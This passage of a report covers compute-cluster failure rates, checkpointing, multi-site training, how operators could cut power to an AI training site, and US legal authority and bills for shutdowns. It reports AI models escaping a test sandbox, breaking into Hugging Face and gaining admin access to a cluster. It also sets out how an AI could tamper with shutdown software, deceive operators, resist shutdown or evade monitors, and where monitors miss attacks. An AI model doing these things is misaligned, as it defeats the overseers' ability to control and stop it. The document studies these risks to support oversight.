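Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. This matches the rate of 6.5 that Kokolis and colleagues measured on older chips. The rate from the 32,000-chip job would instead mean a failure every 50 minutes, and the paper does not explain the difference. Either way, a cluster of this size would have a failure at least once an hour. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate that network links alone would cause a failure within half an hour,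 even if each link lasted five years on average.

| Cluster | Chips | Mean time between interruptions | Implied time per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research cluster (projected) | 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 3.4 years | Kokolis and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years | Salpekar and colleagues |
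| Meta (estimated) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 years | Salpekar and colleagues |

The time per chip is the product of the previous two columns, and the third row assumes eight chips per server. Each chip is fairly reliable, and interruptions are frequent only because there are so many chips.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that a run has to repeat after a failure, but each one takes time to save.

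Let δ be the training time lost to each save, τ the time between saves and *M* the mean time between interruptions. Saving takes up a fraction δ/τ of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys τ/2 of work on average, which costs a fraction τ/(2*M*). The total loss is

*L* = δ/τ + τ/(2*M*).

The first term shrinks as τ grows, while the second increases. Setting the derivative to zero gives −δ/τ² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so the best interval is

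τ = √(2δ*M*),

and the loss at that interval is √(2δ/*M*). Engineers call this the Young–Daly formula, after two researchers who published versions of it in 1974 and 2006.

The table applies the formula to the Llama 3 failure rate and to a cluster with ten times as many chips.

| Chips | *M* | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
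| 163,840 | 18.6 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 163,840 | 18.6 minutes | 1 second | 47 seconds | 4% |

With ten times as many chips, the share of time lost is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Losing a third of the time on a cluster this size is very expensive, and developers can recover most of it by saving faster. Meta must have saved quickly even in 2024, because Llama 3's training lost less than 10% of its time to all causes. By this formula, each save held up training for less than a minute.

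Real runs do not follow the formula exactly. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a run on 504 chips with a mean of 56.2 hours between failures and saves that took 18 seconds. The formula gives a best interval of about 45 minutes, but the operators saved every 2.2 hours. The average failure erased 0.98 hours of work, close to the 1.1 hours, or half an interval, that the formula assumes. Saving too rarely did little harm, since the formula gives a loss of 2.2% of running time instead of 1.3%. The training run for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, saved every 48 minutes, an interval its developers derived in the same way in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

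The formula leaves out the time needed to restart, *R*, which adds a loss of about *R*/*M* however often the run saves. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a 10-minute restart adds a loss of only 5%. But Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting can also take up to 10 minutes on 100,000 chips. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time, before counting the repeated work.

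*SPARe* (2026) gives a formula for this situation:

τ = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(*M* + *R*)).

With a one-minute save, it raises the best interval from 6 to about 8.5 minutes. No interval eliminates the restart time, so the developer has to restart faster or keep a failure from stopping the whole cluster.

### Faster saves and spare machines

*GoCkpt* (2025) argues that the main problem is the overhead of each save and reload, not the interval between them. A common solution is to copy the run's state into the memory of other machines while training continues. Wan and colleagues measured a pause of 13 seconds per save with the standard method on about 16,000 chips. Their own method reduced the pause to 0.02 seconds, so they could save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. They keep each backup outside the group of machines they would remove together after a fault.

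Google used a similar approach for its first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), when part of the cluster failed, it recovered from an intact copy of the model in memory. Compared with earlier models, this helped raise the share of time the largest training job spent on useful work from 85% to 97%.

The system that Salpekar and colleagues describe also writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, because copies in memory would not survive a site-wide power cut. At about 20 seconds per step, such a cut would destroy up to 33 minutes of work, and about 17 on average.

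*Leto* (2026) describes a method that recovers from some failures on the surviving hardware and needs checkpoints only for the rest. If a fraction *h* of failures can be handled without a checkpoint, the mean time between failures that need one rises from *M* to *M*/(1 − *h*). With *h* at 75%, this time is four times as long, which halves the loss from saving checkpoints and repeating work.

Spare machines shorten the restart because the job doesn't have to wait for a repair. The developers of K2 kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. Wan and colleagues also keep only four for a job on 1,024 machines, which is enough in 99% of cases. The spares have already passed their checks and loaded the necessary software. If more than four machines fail at once, such as when a network switch failure takes 32 offline, the system has to find the remaining replacements elsewhere.

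Google's hardware makes it easier to replace a failed part. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine with 9,216 chips in blocks of 64. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 spare blocks. Optical switches with tiny movable mirrors connect the blocks, so a job can replace a broken block with a spare from anywhere in the machine, not just an adjacent one.

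Frequent restarts are also a routine part of training. At ByteDance, 17% of the recorded incidents were deliberate restarts to change the code or data. Wan and colleagues often delay less urgent changes until a failure stops the job anyway. With these methods, a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on useful training, and no single interruption set the job back by more than about 50 minutes.

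### Continuing with fewer chips

Elastic training avoids a full stop by removing the part of the cluster that failed and continuing with the rest. Google used it to train Gemini 2.5, when hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that each reconfiguration took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the job had to wait for healthy machines. Training then continued at about 97% of normal speed until the missing part returned.

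The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to reconfigurations and the other half to rare cases in which the elastic system failed. Around 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats for debugging, so roughly 89% of the run went to progress in training.

Salpekar and colleagues tested elastic training on 98,304 chips, divided into 12 groups that each had a complete copy of the model. When they deliberately shut down one group, the other 11 stopped for about three minutes and then resumed at their normal speed per chip. The run lost another 100 seconds when the missing group rejoined.

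They calculate that this would raise the useful time from 44% to 80%. The calculation assumes a total stall of three minutes per failure:

(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 ≈ 80%.

Here, 8 is the number of minutes with all 12 groups running, and 7 is the number with 11 running. But the two measured stalls add up to about 4.7 minutes, which would give 72%. A software bug and a system that prevents sudden changes in power draw caused about half of the first stall. The researchers had since fixed both but had not repeated the test at full scale.

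Losing a group also reduces the data used in each step, which could affect the model's quality. To test this, the researchers trained smaller models on 256 chips and repeatedly removed up to three groups at once. Progress fluctuated, but the models ended up about as good as those trained without failures. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about frontier models, because the full-scale test was too short to measure quality.

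These methods are hard to compare because each company tests its own system on its own hardware. *FailBench* (2026) says no earlier study had compared them on one cluster with the same schedule of failures across different training designs.

### Errors that don't stop the chips

Failures that leave the cluster running are often the hardest to recover from. A slightly defective chip can produce wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Averaging the gradients then spreads the error to every copy of the model. A checkpoint saved afterwards contains the error too, so the developer may have to go back to a much older one.

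Salpekar and colleagues describe a 32,000-chip job in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. They traced these interruptions to seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. One error affected 32 consecutive weights in a model with two trillion weights.

Google now checks for hardware corruption by immediately repeating any training step with suspicious results. During the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption. Engineers could then identify a bad chip within minutes instead of hours.

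Compared with this, a power cut is easy to diagnose. Everyone knows that it happened, and the checkpoints saved before it are normally sound.

### Training at several sites

The largest training runs are outgrowing single buildings. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, writes that clusters are spreading across sites because each site has limited power and cooling.

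Google combined chips in several data centers to train Gemini Ultra in 2023 and again for Gemini 2.5. Meta's elastic test used four buildings close to one another. Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The research firm SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also carrying out plans to train across several campuses.

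Chips that share one copy of the model communicate many times during each training step, so they have to be close together. Copies at different sites need to exchange only their gradients, once per step. Meta keeps each copy within one building because messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

For synchronous training over long distances, the amount of data is a bigger problem than the delay. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through optical fiber, which hardly matters if a step takes 20 seconds. But a model with a trillion weights produces a trillion gradients per step. At two bytes each, they total two terabytes, and sending them within 20 seconds requires a connection of 800 gigabits per second.

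Looser coordination between chips needs much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups that train separately, and each group could be a whole site. A central program divides the weights into 24 fragments and merges the groups' results for one fragment per step, so it updates each fragment only once every 24 steps. This needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary synchronous training.

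The central program can proceed with only one group, so if a group fails, the others continue training. When the failed group returns, it copies the current state from a working group and rejoins. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed once a year on average, which produced a failure every 26 seconds. Eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a single elastic cluster. This result may not carry over to frontier runs, because the failures were simulated and the models had at most nine billion weights.

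The effect of losing a site depends on which of these designs the developer uses:

- In a synchronous run without elasticity, every site stops. The job can restart without the lost site if the others have a checkpoint and enough chips.
- An elastic run pauses and then continues more slowly. If Meta's 12 groups were spread evenly over the four buildings, losing one building would leave nine groups and 75% of the speed.
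- With the looser coordination of Douillard and colleagues, the remaining sites would not need to pause.

Meta's full-scale test removed only one group, so it did not show that a run could survive the loss of a building. The smaller experiments came closer to showing this. In the harshest one, three groups were missing for 4,000 steps, which would be about 22 hours at the full-scale pace.

The software that coordinates the sites could still be a weak point. A single program controlled all the chips for Gemini 2.5, and the looser design depends on the program that merges the results. If the lost site ran that program, the other sites would probably have to stop until it restarted elsewhere. Deliberately cutting power to a site that doesn't run the program might only slow the training run down.

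### What a power cut costs

Suppose a 90-day run uses a single site, and a power failure like the one at Google's London data center in October 2026 keeps the site offline for six hours. The run would lose those six hours, about 17 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint, and perhaps 10 minutes for the restart. That is roughly six and a half hours, or 0.3% of the planned training time. A three-day outage, which may be closer to what happened at Abilene in early 2026, would add about 3%.

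Staff may first have to repair equipment and check the storage, and if the latest checkpoint is damaged, the run has to restart from an earlier one. But the developer has already used the same software to reload checkpoints after hundreds of smaller failures.

Some companies may accept more power cuts in exchange for cheaper sites. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Microsoft's Atlanta site relies on the grid and has no on-site generators or UPS. A power cut there would delay a run with sound checkpoints by anywhere from minutes, if other sites could carry on, to days, if the site needed major repairs.

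## How would operators switch a cluster off on purpose, and how long would it take?

The quickest way to stop a training run is to cancel the job in software, which usually takes seconds or minutes. Cutting the power affects more of the site, but a data center's backup systems are designed to keep the power on. Without a plan, cutting power to a whole site can take more than an hour.

The table lists the main methods, from narrowest to broadest. Except in the last row, the times are rough estimates. They apply to one site and are measured from when someone gives the order.

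| Method | Who carries it out | Time to take effect | What keeps running | What a restart requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the job in software | The developer's engineers | Seconds to minutes | All the equipment and any other jobs | Loading a checkpoint (minutes) |
| Power down racks | Data center staff, usually remotely | Minutes to an hour | Cooling, storage and other racks | Starting and testing the servers (hours) |
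| Press an emergency power off button | Anyone in the room | Seconds | Other rooms and buildings | Checking the room, restoring power and testing the equipment (hours or longer) |
| Open the main breakers and shut down backup power | The site's electrical staff | Minutes with a rehearsed plan | Anything on batteries, until they run down | Bringing back power, cooling, network and servers in turn (hours to days) |
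| Have the utility disconnect the site while staff shut down backup power | The utility and the site's staff | About 90 minutes in a 2021 fire | Anything on batteries, until they run down | The same steps, after the utility reconnects the site |

Different companies may control these switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner" and notes that this may not be the technology's developer. At Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI could presumably cancel its own job, but it would probably have to ask another company to cut the power.

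### Stopping the job in software

A training job consists of thousands of copies of a program, which a scheduler starts on the cluster's machines. To stop the job, an engineer cancels it, and the scheduler ends every copy. Saving a checkpoint first might add a minute. Afterward, the chips stay on but do little work.

The engineer has to cancel the whole job, not just end the program on some of the machines. Otherwise, the recovery software could treat the missing machines as a hardware failure and restart the run.

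If a run spans several sites, cancelling the job can stop it at all of them, whereas someone would have to cut the power at each site separately.

This method's main weakness is that it relies on software that a dangerous model might have tampered with. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI does not describe any attempt by the models to block a shutdown, but a model with that access might be able to interfere with one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI system could compromise the computers that would carry out a shutdown order, or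 feed operators false data so that nobody gives the order.

### Powering down racks

Data center staff can switch servers off remotely. A typical server has a small management processor that has its own network connection and works even when the main processors have crashed or are off.

Remote control matters because there are so many racks. A 103-megawatt building at Abilene would hold about 790 racks if each used 130 kilowatts. One person switching them off by hand, at one minute per rack, would take about 13 hours, while a remote command can go to all of them at once.

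Remote shutdowns have sometimes been slow. During the July 2026 cooling failure in the Netherlands, Google's engineers took 55 minutes to switch off the remaining machines they could reach. They were also dealing with several equipment failures, so a planned shutdown could be much faster.

Switching off the racks that hold the chips can leave the storage running, so the checkpoints stay available. This makes it easier to resume the run on the same cluster or another one.

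### The emergency power off button

An emergency power off (EPO) control is usually a red button near the exit of a computer room. UC San Diego's instructions for one server room, *Emergency Power Off*, say that pressing any of the room's EPO buttons cuts power to all its equipment and circuits. People are supposed to look for technical staff first, but anyone may press a button if there is danger and no staff member is available.

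The emergency power off (EPO) button is mainly meant to protect people from electric shock when sprinklers or firefighters spray water on the equipment. EPI-AP, a data center services company, notes that the fire alarm panel can also trigger the shutdown. An EPO system also has to cut off the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), because the UPS batteries would otherwise keep the equipment live.

In the United States, the relevant rules come from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure* (2017) traces NFPA 75, the fire standard for computer rooms, to a 1959 fire at a Pentagon data center, where magnetic tape stored too close to a light bulb ignited. The NFPA also publishes the National Electrical Code, which state and local governments adopt into law.

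Article 645 of the code lets owners of computer rooms use wiring methods that the general rules do not allow, provided they have a way to cut the power quickly. NANOG's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a post on a mailing list for network engineers, traces this arrangement to IBM's specifications for mainframe rooms in the 1950s. The post adds that many people, including licensed electricians, misunderstand the rule. A room wired under the general rules does not need the shutoff.

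### Why operators design the button out

People have often pressed the button by mistake. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* says accidental presses have historically been "a major cause of data center outages" and that people usually mistook the button for a door release. IEEE describes the same mistake and warns that old installations are still in use. Neither source gives a count, so the claim rests on industry experience.

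*Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) reports that a disgruntled technician pressed the emergency power-off button at the data center that controls California's power grid. Officials said the outage could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday.

Even rare accidental presses can easily outnumber real emergencies. If people at a site pressed the button by accident once every 20 years, and a fire required it once every 500 years, there would be 25 accidental presses for every necessary one. The operator would bear the cost of each accident, while the button mainly protects firefighters and others in the room.

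The 2011 edition of the code made it easier for owners to avoid this risk. Before then, a computer room under Article 645 needed a control at each principal exit. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* quotes David Boston, a data center consultant, who said owners could now negotiate a different location with the local authority. They could also leave the button out entirely if they met stricter conditions and the authority agreed. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, these conditions are:

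- an approved procedure for cutting power and airflow in the room or zone
- qualified staff who are always available to show emergency responders how to disconnect the power
- a smoke detection system
- a suitable fire suppression system
- cables under a raised floor that meet specified requirements

The code change is direct evidence of a conflict between uptime and ease of shutdown. It let operators replace a button that anyone could press with a procedure that needs trained staff, and the headline about it called the safety control a "vulnerability". An operator that makes this replacement can still cut the power, but only if staff are present, know the procedure and are willing to carry it out.

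AI training sites have less reason than most data centers to remove the emergency power-off button. An accidental press can cause a long outage because the computers lose power without shutting down properly, but a training run can resume from a checkpoint and has no customers waiting on it. However, one button covers only a room or zone, so it might not stop a run that uses a whole building.

Some proposals for AI chips involve a similar trade-off. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who suggests that chips could stop working unless they receive an authorized message every minute. Withholding the messages would stop a cluster even if nobody could reach its power controls, but a network fault that blocked them could also stop it.

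### Cutting off a whole site

Opening a data center's main breakers has the same effect as a blackout, so staff also have to keep the generators from starting. The computers then run on batteries until the batteries are empty or someone disconnects them.

A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so operators would spend most of a shutdown reaching the right people and completing the steps safely. The site's controls can add to the delay. In Google's London outage in October 2026, a controller with a misleading sensor reading blocked a command from staff trying to restore power. A control system built to keep the computers on could similarly block an improvised attempt to turn them off.

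A utility can disconnect the site from the grid, but it cannot switch off the backup power. Colgan and colleagues describe six levels of response to an AI system that has escaped control, from monitoring to grid disconnection, which they put last because it is the least precise and most costly. They also list backup power as a reason disconnection might fail. Their paper mainly covers trained models in use, which need much less computing power than training and can run at more sites, but backup power would cause the same problem at a training site.

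Operators of some new sites plan to use on-site generation, rather than the utility, as their main power supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by the risk analysis firm Occam Edge of 12 such projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Staff would have to shut down the on-site power plant to stop such a site.

### How long it took to cut the power in Strasbourg

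The most detailed public record of an emergency power cut comes from a fire on March 10, 2021, at a data center in Strasbourg, France, owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud. The fire destroyed one building and damaged two others. Nobody was hurt, but about 3.6 million websites were offline at the worst point.

The official investigation, BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), gives this timeline:

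| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 12:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 12:58 | The order to cut the site's power goes out |
| 1:13 | OVH cuts backup power to the burning building |
| 1:28 | OVH cuts backup power to the other three buildings |
| 1:50 | The utility disconnects the site remotely |
| 2:14 | Firefighters still find current in the burning building |
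| About 2:30 | The site is electrically safe, by the investigators' estimate |
| 3:28 | The fire service records no current on the site |

Investigators estimated that making the site safe took 92 minutes from the order. The fire service's record implies two and a half hours. DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud’s data center fire* gives "nearly three hours", which roughly matches the time from the first call to 3:28.

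The sources disagree about what happened at 3:28. Donelan (2022), in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, summarizes press coverage of the fire service's own report and says the site was disconnected at 3:28, when there was still current in the UPS equipment. The investigators also spoke to the utility, which put its remote disconnection at 1:50, so their timeline is probably more reliable for that step. But they only estimated when the site became safe, which could have been later than 2:30.

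BEA-RI identifies several reasons for the delay. The site had no accessible switch that cut all power. The utility would not work on the substation that fed the burning building because OVH owned it, and the fire then made the equipment on site too dangerous to approach. The utility's team arrived at 1:27 and had to arrange a disconnection further up the network.

Backup power caused further problems. The generators would have started automatically when the grid supply stopped, even with the building on fire, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. The batteries then kept supplying power for an estimated 20 minutes, and nobody had known beforehand how long they would last. The investigators concluded that duplicate power supplies and generators, though essential in normal operation, can hinder the emergency services if a site has no prepared shutdown procedure.

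The Strasbourg fire is only a rough guide to an AI emergency. Without a fire, staff could have reached the substations, and cutting the power might have taken much less time. But everyone there wanted the power off, and flames and smoke made the danger obvious. The order came 23 minutes after the alarm. People might argue for much longer about whether a model was dangerous enough to justify shutting down a site.

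The investigators recommended that OVH create emergency procedures for cutting the power and practice them in drills. OVH (2022) replied that it had introduced such procedures, revised its electrical documentation and arranged for fire services to visit all its sites. It was also installing remote switches that cut power to one zone at a time, so that an emergency in one area would not disconnect customers elsewhere. In its reply, OVH did not mention drills or say how long a shutdown would now take.

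Restarting after a fire is also slow. DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud begins process of restarting three of its Strasbourg data centers* reports that staff had to restore power and network connections, clean smoke from some servers, inspect the others and check the water cooling before switching the machines on. Most of this work would be unnecessary after a planned shutdown with no fire.

### What AI companies say they can do

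AI companies say they can stop their systems, but they have published little about how they would cut the power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI labs have ways to pull the plug and that Anthropic has systems in place (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*). He also asked whether the law should require a kill switch that a third party could verify.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that powerful AI systems have no single off button or plug because they run across many computers. Companies are instead building systems that detect suspicious behavior, stop individual AI agents and cut off the resources those agents need.

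OpenAI has described its procedure in the most detail. Automated monitors examine its models' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

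If each step took its full 30 minutes, staff would pause the activity about an hour after the monitors detected it. Cancelling the job would add little time. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Autonomous procedures would remove the wait for a human decision, but a false alarm could then cause an unnecessary shutdown.

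Axios reports that Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. A fast shutdown switch would be of little use if nobody noticed the attack. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, the monitors caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had voluntarily paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. This is good evidence that a developer can enforce a pause on itself, but weak evidence of how quickly one could stop a run in an emergency.

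Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial" to make. He thought the greater problem was that companies have little incentive to use one, since shutting down a system is costly and could put them behind competitors. The Strasbourg fire suggests that a shutdown can also be technically difficult at a site whose operator has not prepared for it.

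No AI company appears to have published an account of a drill in which it powered down a cluster, or a measurement of how long that takes. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are making contingency plans and running scenarios of a runaway AI, but a company can run such a scenario as a discussion, without switching anything off.

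The July 2026 incident is the closest thing to a measured shutdown. In its technical report, OpenAI says that a security alert came on July 19 and that staff stopped the active tests soon after investigating it. By July 23, teams had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the specific model at issue and of models derived from it. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had overlooked.

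These dates show that finding every running copy of a model can take much longer than stopping the first one, even for a model that only a few employees used. They don't measure how fast OpenAI could stop a model if it already knew what to shut down, because staff spent part of the time working out what had happened.

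## Who has the authority to order a shutdown?

In the United States, only the developer clearly has the authority to stop a frontier training run because the model seems dangerous. Grid operators can disconnect a data center, but their powers are meant for preventing blackouts, and the computers often keep running on generators. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills that would let a federal official halt dangerous models but had passed none of them.

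### The developer and the owner of the site

A developer can stop its own run at any time without anyone else's permission. The difficult questions are internal, such as which employees may give the order when senior managers are unavailable.

Often, as at Abilene, the developer does not own the chips or the building. An owner can normally shut down equipment to protect people or property, as OVH did during the Strasbourg fire. Cutting off a developer because of what its model might do is riskier, because the developer could deny that the model was dangerous and sue for breach of contract, and it would know much more about the model than the owner did. Contracts for AI computing are mostly confidential, so it is unclear whether any give the owner the right to cut off a developer for this reason. An owner would probably do so only if the developer asked or if a court or government ordered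 it.

Local officials also have some authority, because American building codes commonly let them disconnect a building's utilities to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. Cities use this power for fires and unsafe wiring, and an official who used it to shut down an AI model would probably face a legal challenge.

### Powers that protect the grid

Texas has an unusually explicit law on disconnecting data centers. Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which became law in June 2025, applies to customers that draw at least 75 MW. Before a utility connects such a customer, it must have the equipment and procedures to cut the customer's power during emergency load shedding. This requirement covers sites that connect after 2025, so it may not apply to the whole Abilene campus.

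SB 6 also gives ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, a milder option. When an emergency is approaching, ERCOT can tell a large site with backup generators either to use them or to reduce its demand. A company in the middle of a training run would presumably choose the generators.

SB 6 lets ERCOT disconnect a site only during a grid emergency, regardless of what the site's computers are doing, and disconnection cuts off only the site's grid supply. Some commentators have called SB 6 a "kill switch" law, but these limits make that label misleading for an AI emergency.

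Federal emergency orders have the same limits. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity. Hanson's *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* describes how the Energy Department used it during two heat waves. On June 30, the department allowed PJM to have transmission owners curtail supply to large customers with backup generation, including data centers, but only as a last resort before households lost power. A second order, for July 14 to 21, also covered the use of backup generators at large sites.

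PJM came close to using the first order. On July 2, power plant breakdowns and other forced outages reached 18,100 MW, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800 MW. That evening, PJM issued its 15-minute warning about backup generators for large customers around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia.

The department limited the June order to sites that could keep running without the grid. This limit makes sense for freeing up electricity with as little disruption as possible, but it makes the order a poor tool for halting a training run.

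A newer PJM plan could affect computing more directly. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that PJM wants to register new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and record whether they have their own power supply. From June 2027, during a shortage, PJM could curtail customers without their own generation before turning to its usual emergency measures, and would pay them for the interruption. A site with no backup power would have to stop some of its computers. But because PJM aims to cover a shortage of power plants, a site with only emergency diesel generators might count as having no generation of its own. If PJM then curtailed its grid power, the site could keep its computers running on diesel.

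The Energy Secretary might try to use section 202(c) against a dangerous model. The section applies to emergencies from "other causes" as well as shortages, so a government lawyer could argue that it covers an AI emergency. But orders under the section concern the generation and delivery of electricity, and a court might reject one whose real purpose was to stop a computation.

### Two bills for two kinds of emergency

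On July 23, 2026, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills that would create shutdown powers specifically for AI. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would amend the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broader AI safety bill whose section 8 deals with emergency orders.

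The table compares them as introduced.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Can the order stop training? | No | Yes |
| Duration | No stated limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
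| Must companies be able to shut down their models? | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Does the government verify compliance? | Yes | No specific requirement |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million per day | $10 million per violation per day |

The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with finished models. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. Rep. Lieu's office describes a graduated response in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, ranging from slowing a system down to shutting it off completely. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the trigger could be a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A model would also trigger the response if it resisted a shutdown or hid its actions from a monitor.

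The bill would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A company that trained a powerful model but sold nothing would not have to build a shutdown mechanism.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", so it covers training. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading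 human control.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company qualifies as a frontier developer once it has started training one. This wording matters because a run takes time to reach the threshold. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of the peak. One building at Abilene, with the computing power of about 127,000 H100s, would therefore need

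10²⁶ / (127,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 million seconds,

or about 23 days. If the bill covered only developers that had already passed the threshold, a new developer could train for three weeks before the Secretary could intervene.

Neither bill clearly covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts incidents during structured testing. OpenAI might argue that this exemption applied, and the government might reply that the test ended when the models escaped. The FRONTIER Act does cover unsupervised cyberattacks, but the Secretary would have to show that this one threatened deaths or damage on a much larger scale.

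### How an order under the FRONTIER Act would work

The Secretary of Commerce could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the risk was imminent. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the Secretary could skip this step but would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would set a deadline for compliance.

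The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A court could suspend the provisional order in the meantime only on constitutional grounds. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with full written findings. The developer could challenge that order in a federal court in Washington.

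One provisional order and one final order could keep a run stopped for at most 45 + 90 = 135 days. A six-month suspension would therefore need at least one renewal, and the Secretary would have to find that the danger still existed. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit, but it also has no clear process for deciding when a shutdown should end.

By default, an order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover any model made by modifying the original model's weights. A developer that resumed training from a checkpoint at another site would still violate the order. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knew about the order and took part in the prohibited work. That could include the company that owned the chips, although section 8 does not explicitly require anyone to cut the power.

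The fines alone might not deter a large developer. If computing time costs $2 per hour for the equivalent of one H100, a cluster the size of Abilene uses about $49 million worth per day, which is more than either bill's basic daily penalty. Obeying an order would cost the developer less than that, however, because it could use the chips for other work, and several violations could multiply the FRONTIER Act's fine. That bill also has stronger deterrents than fines. A person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

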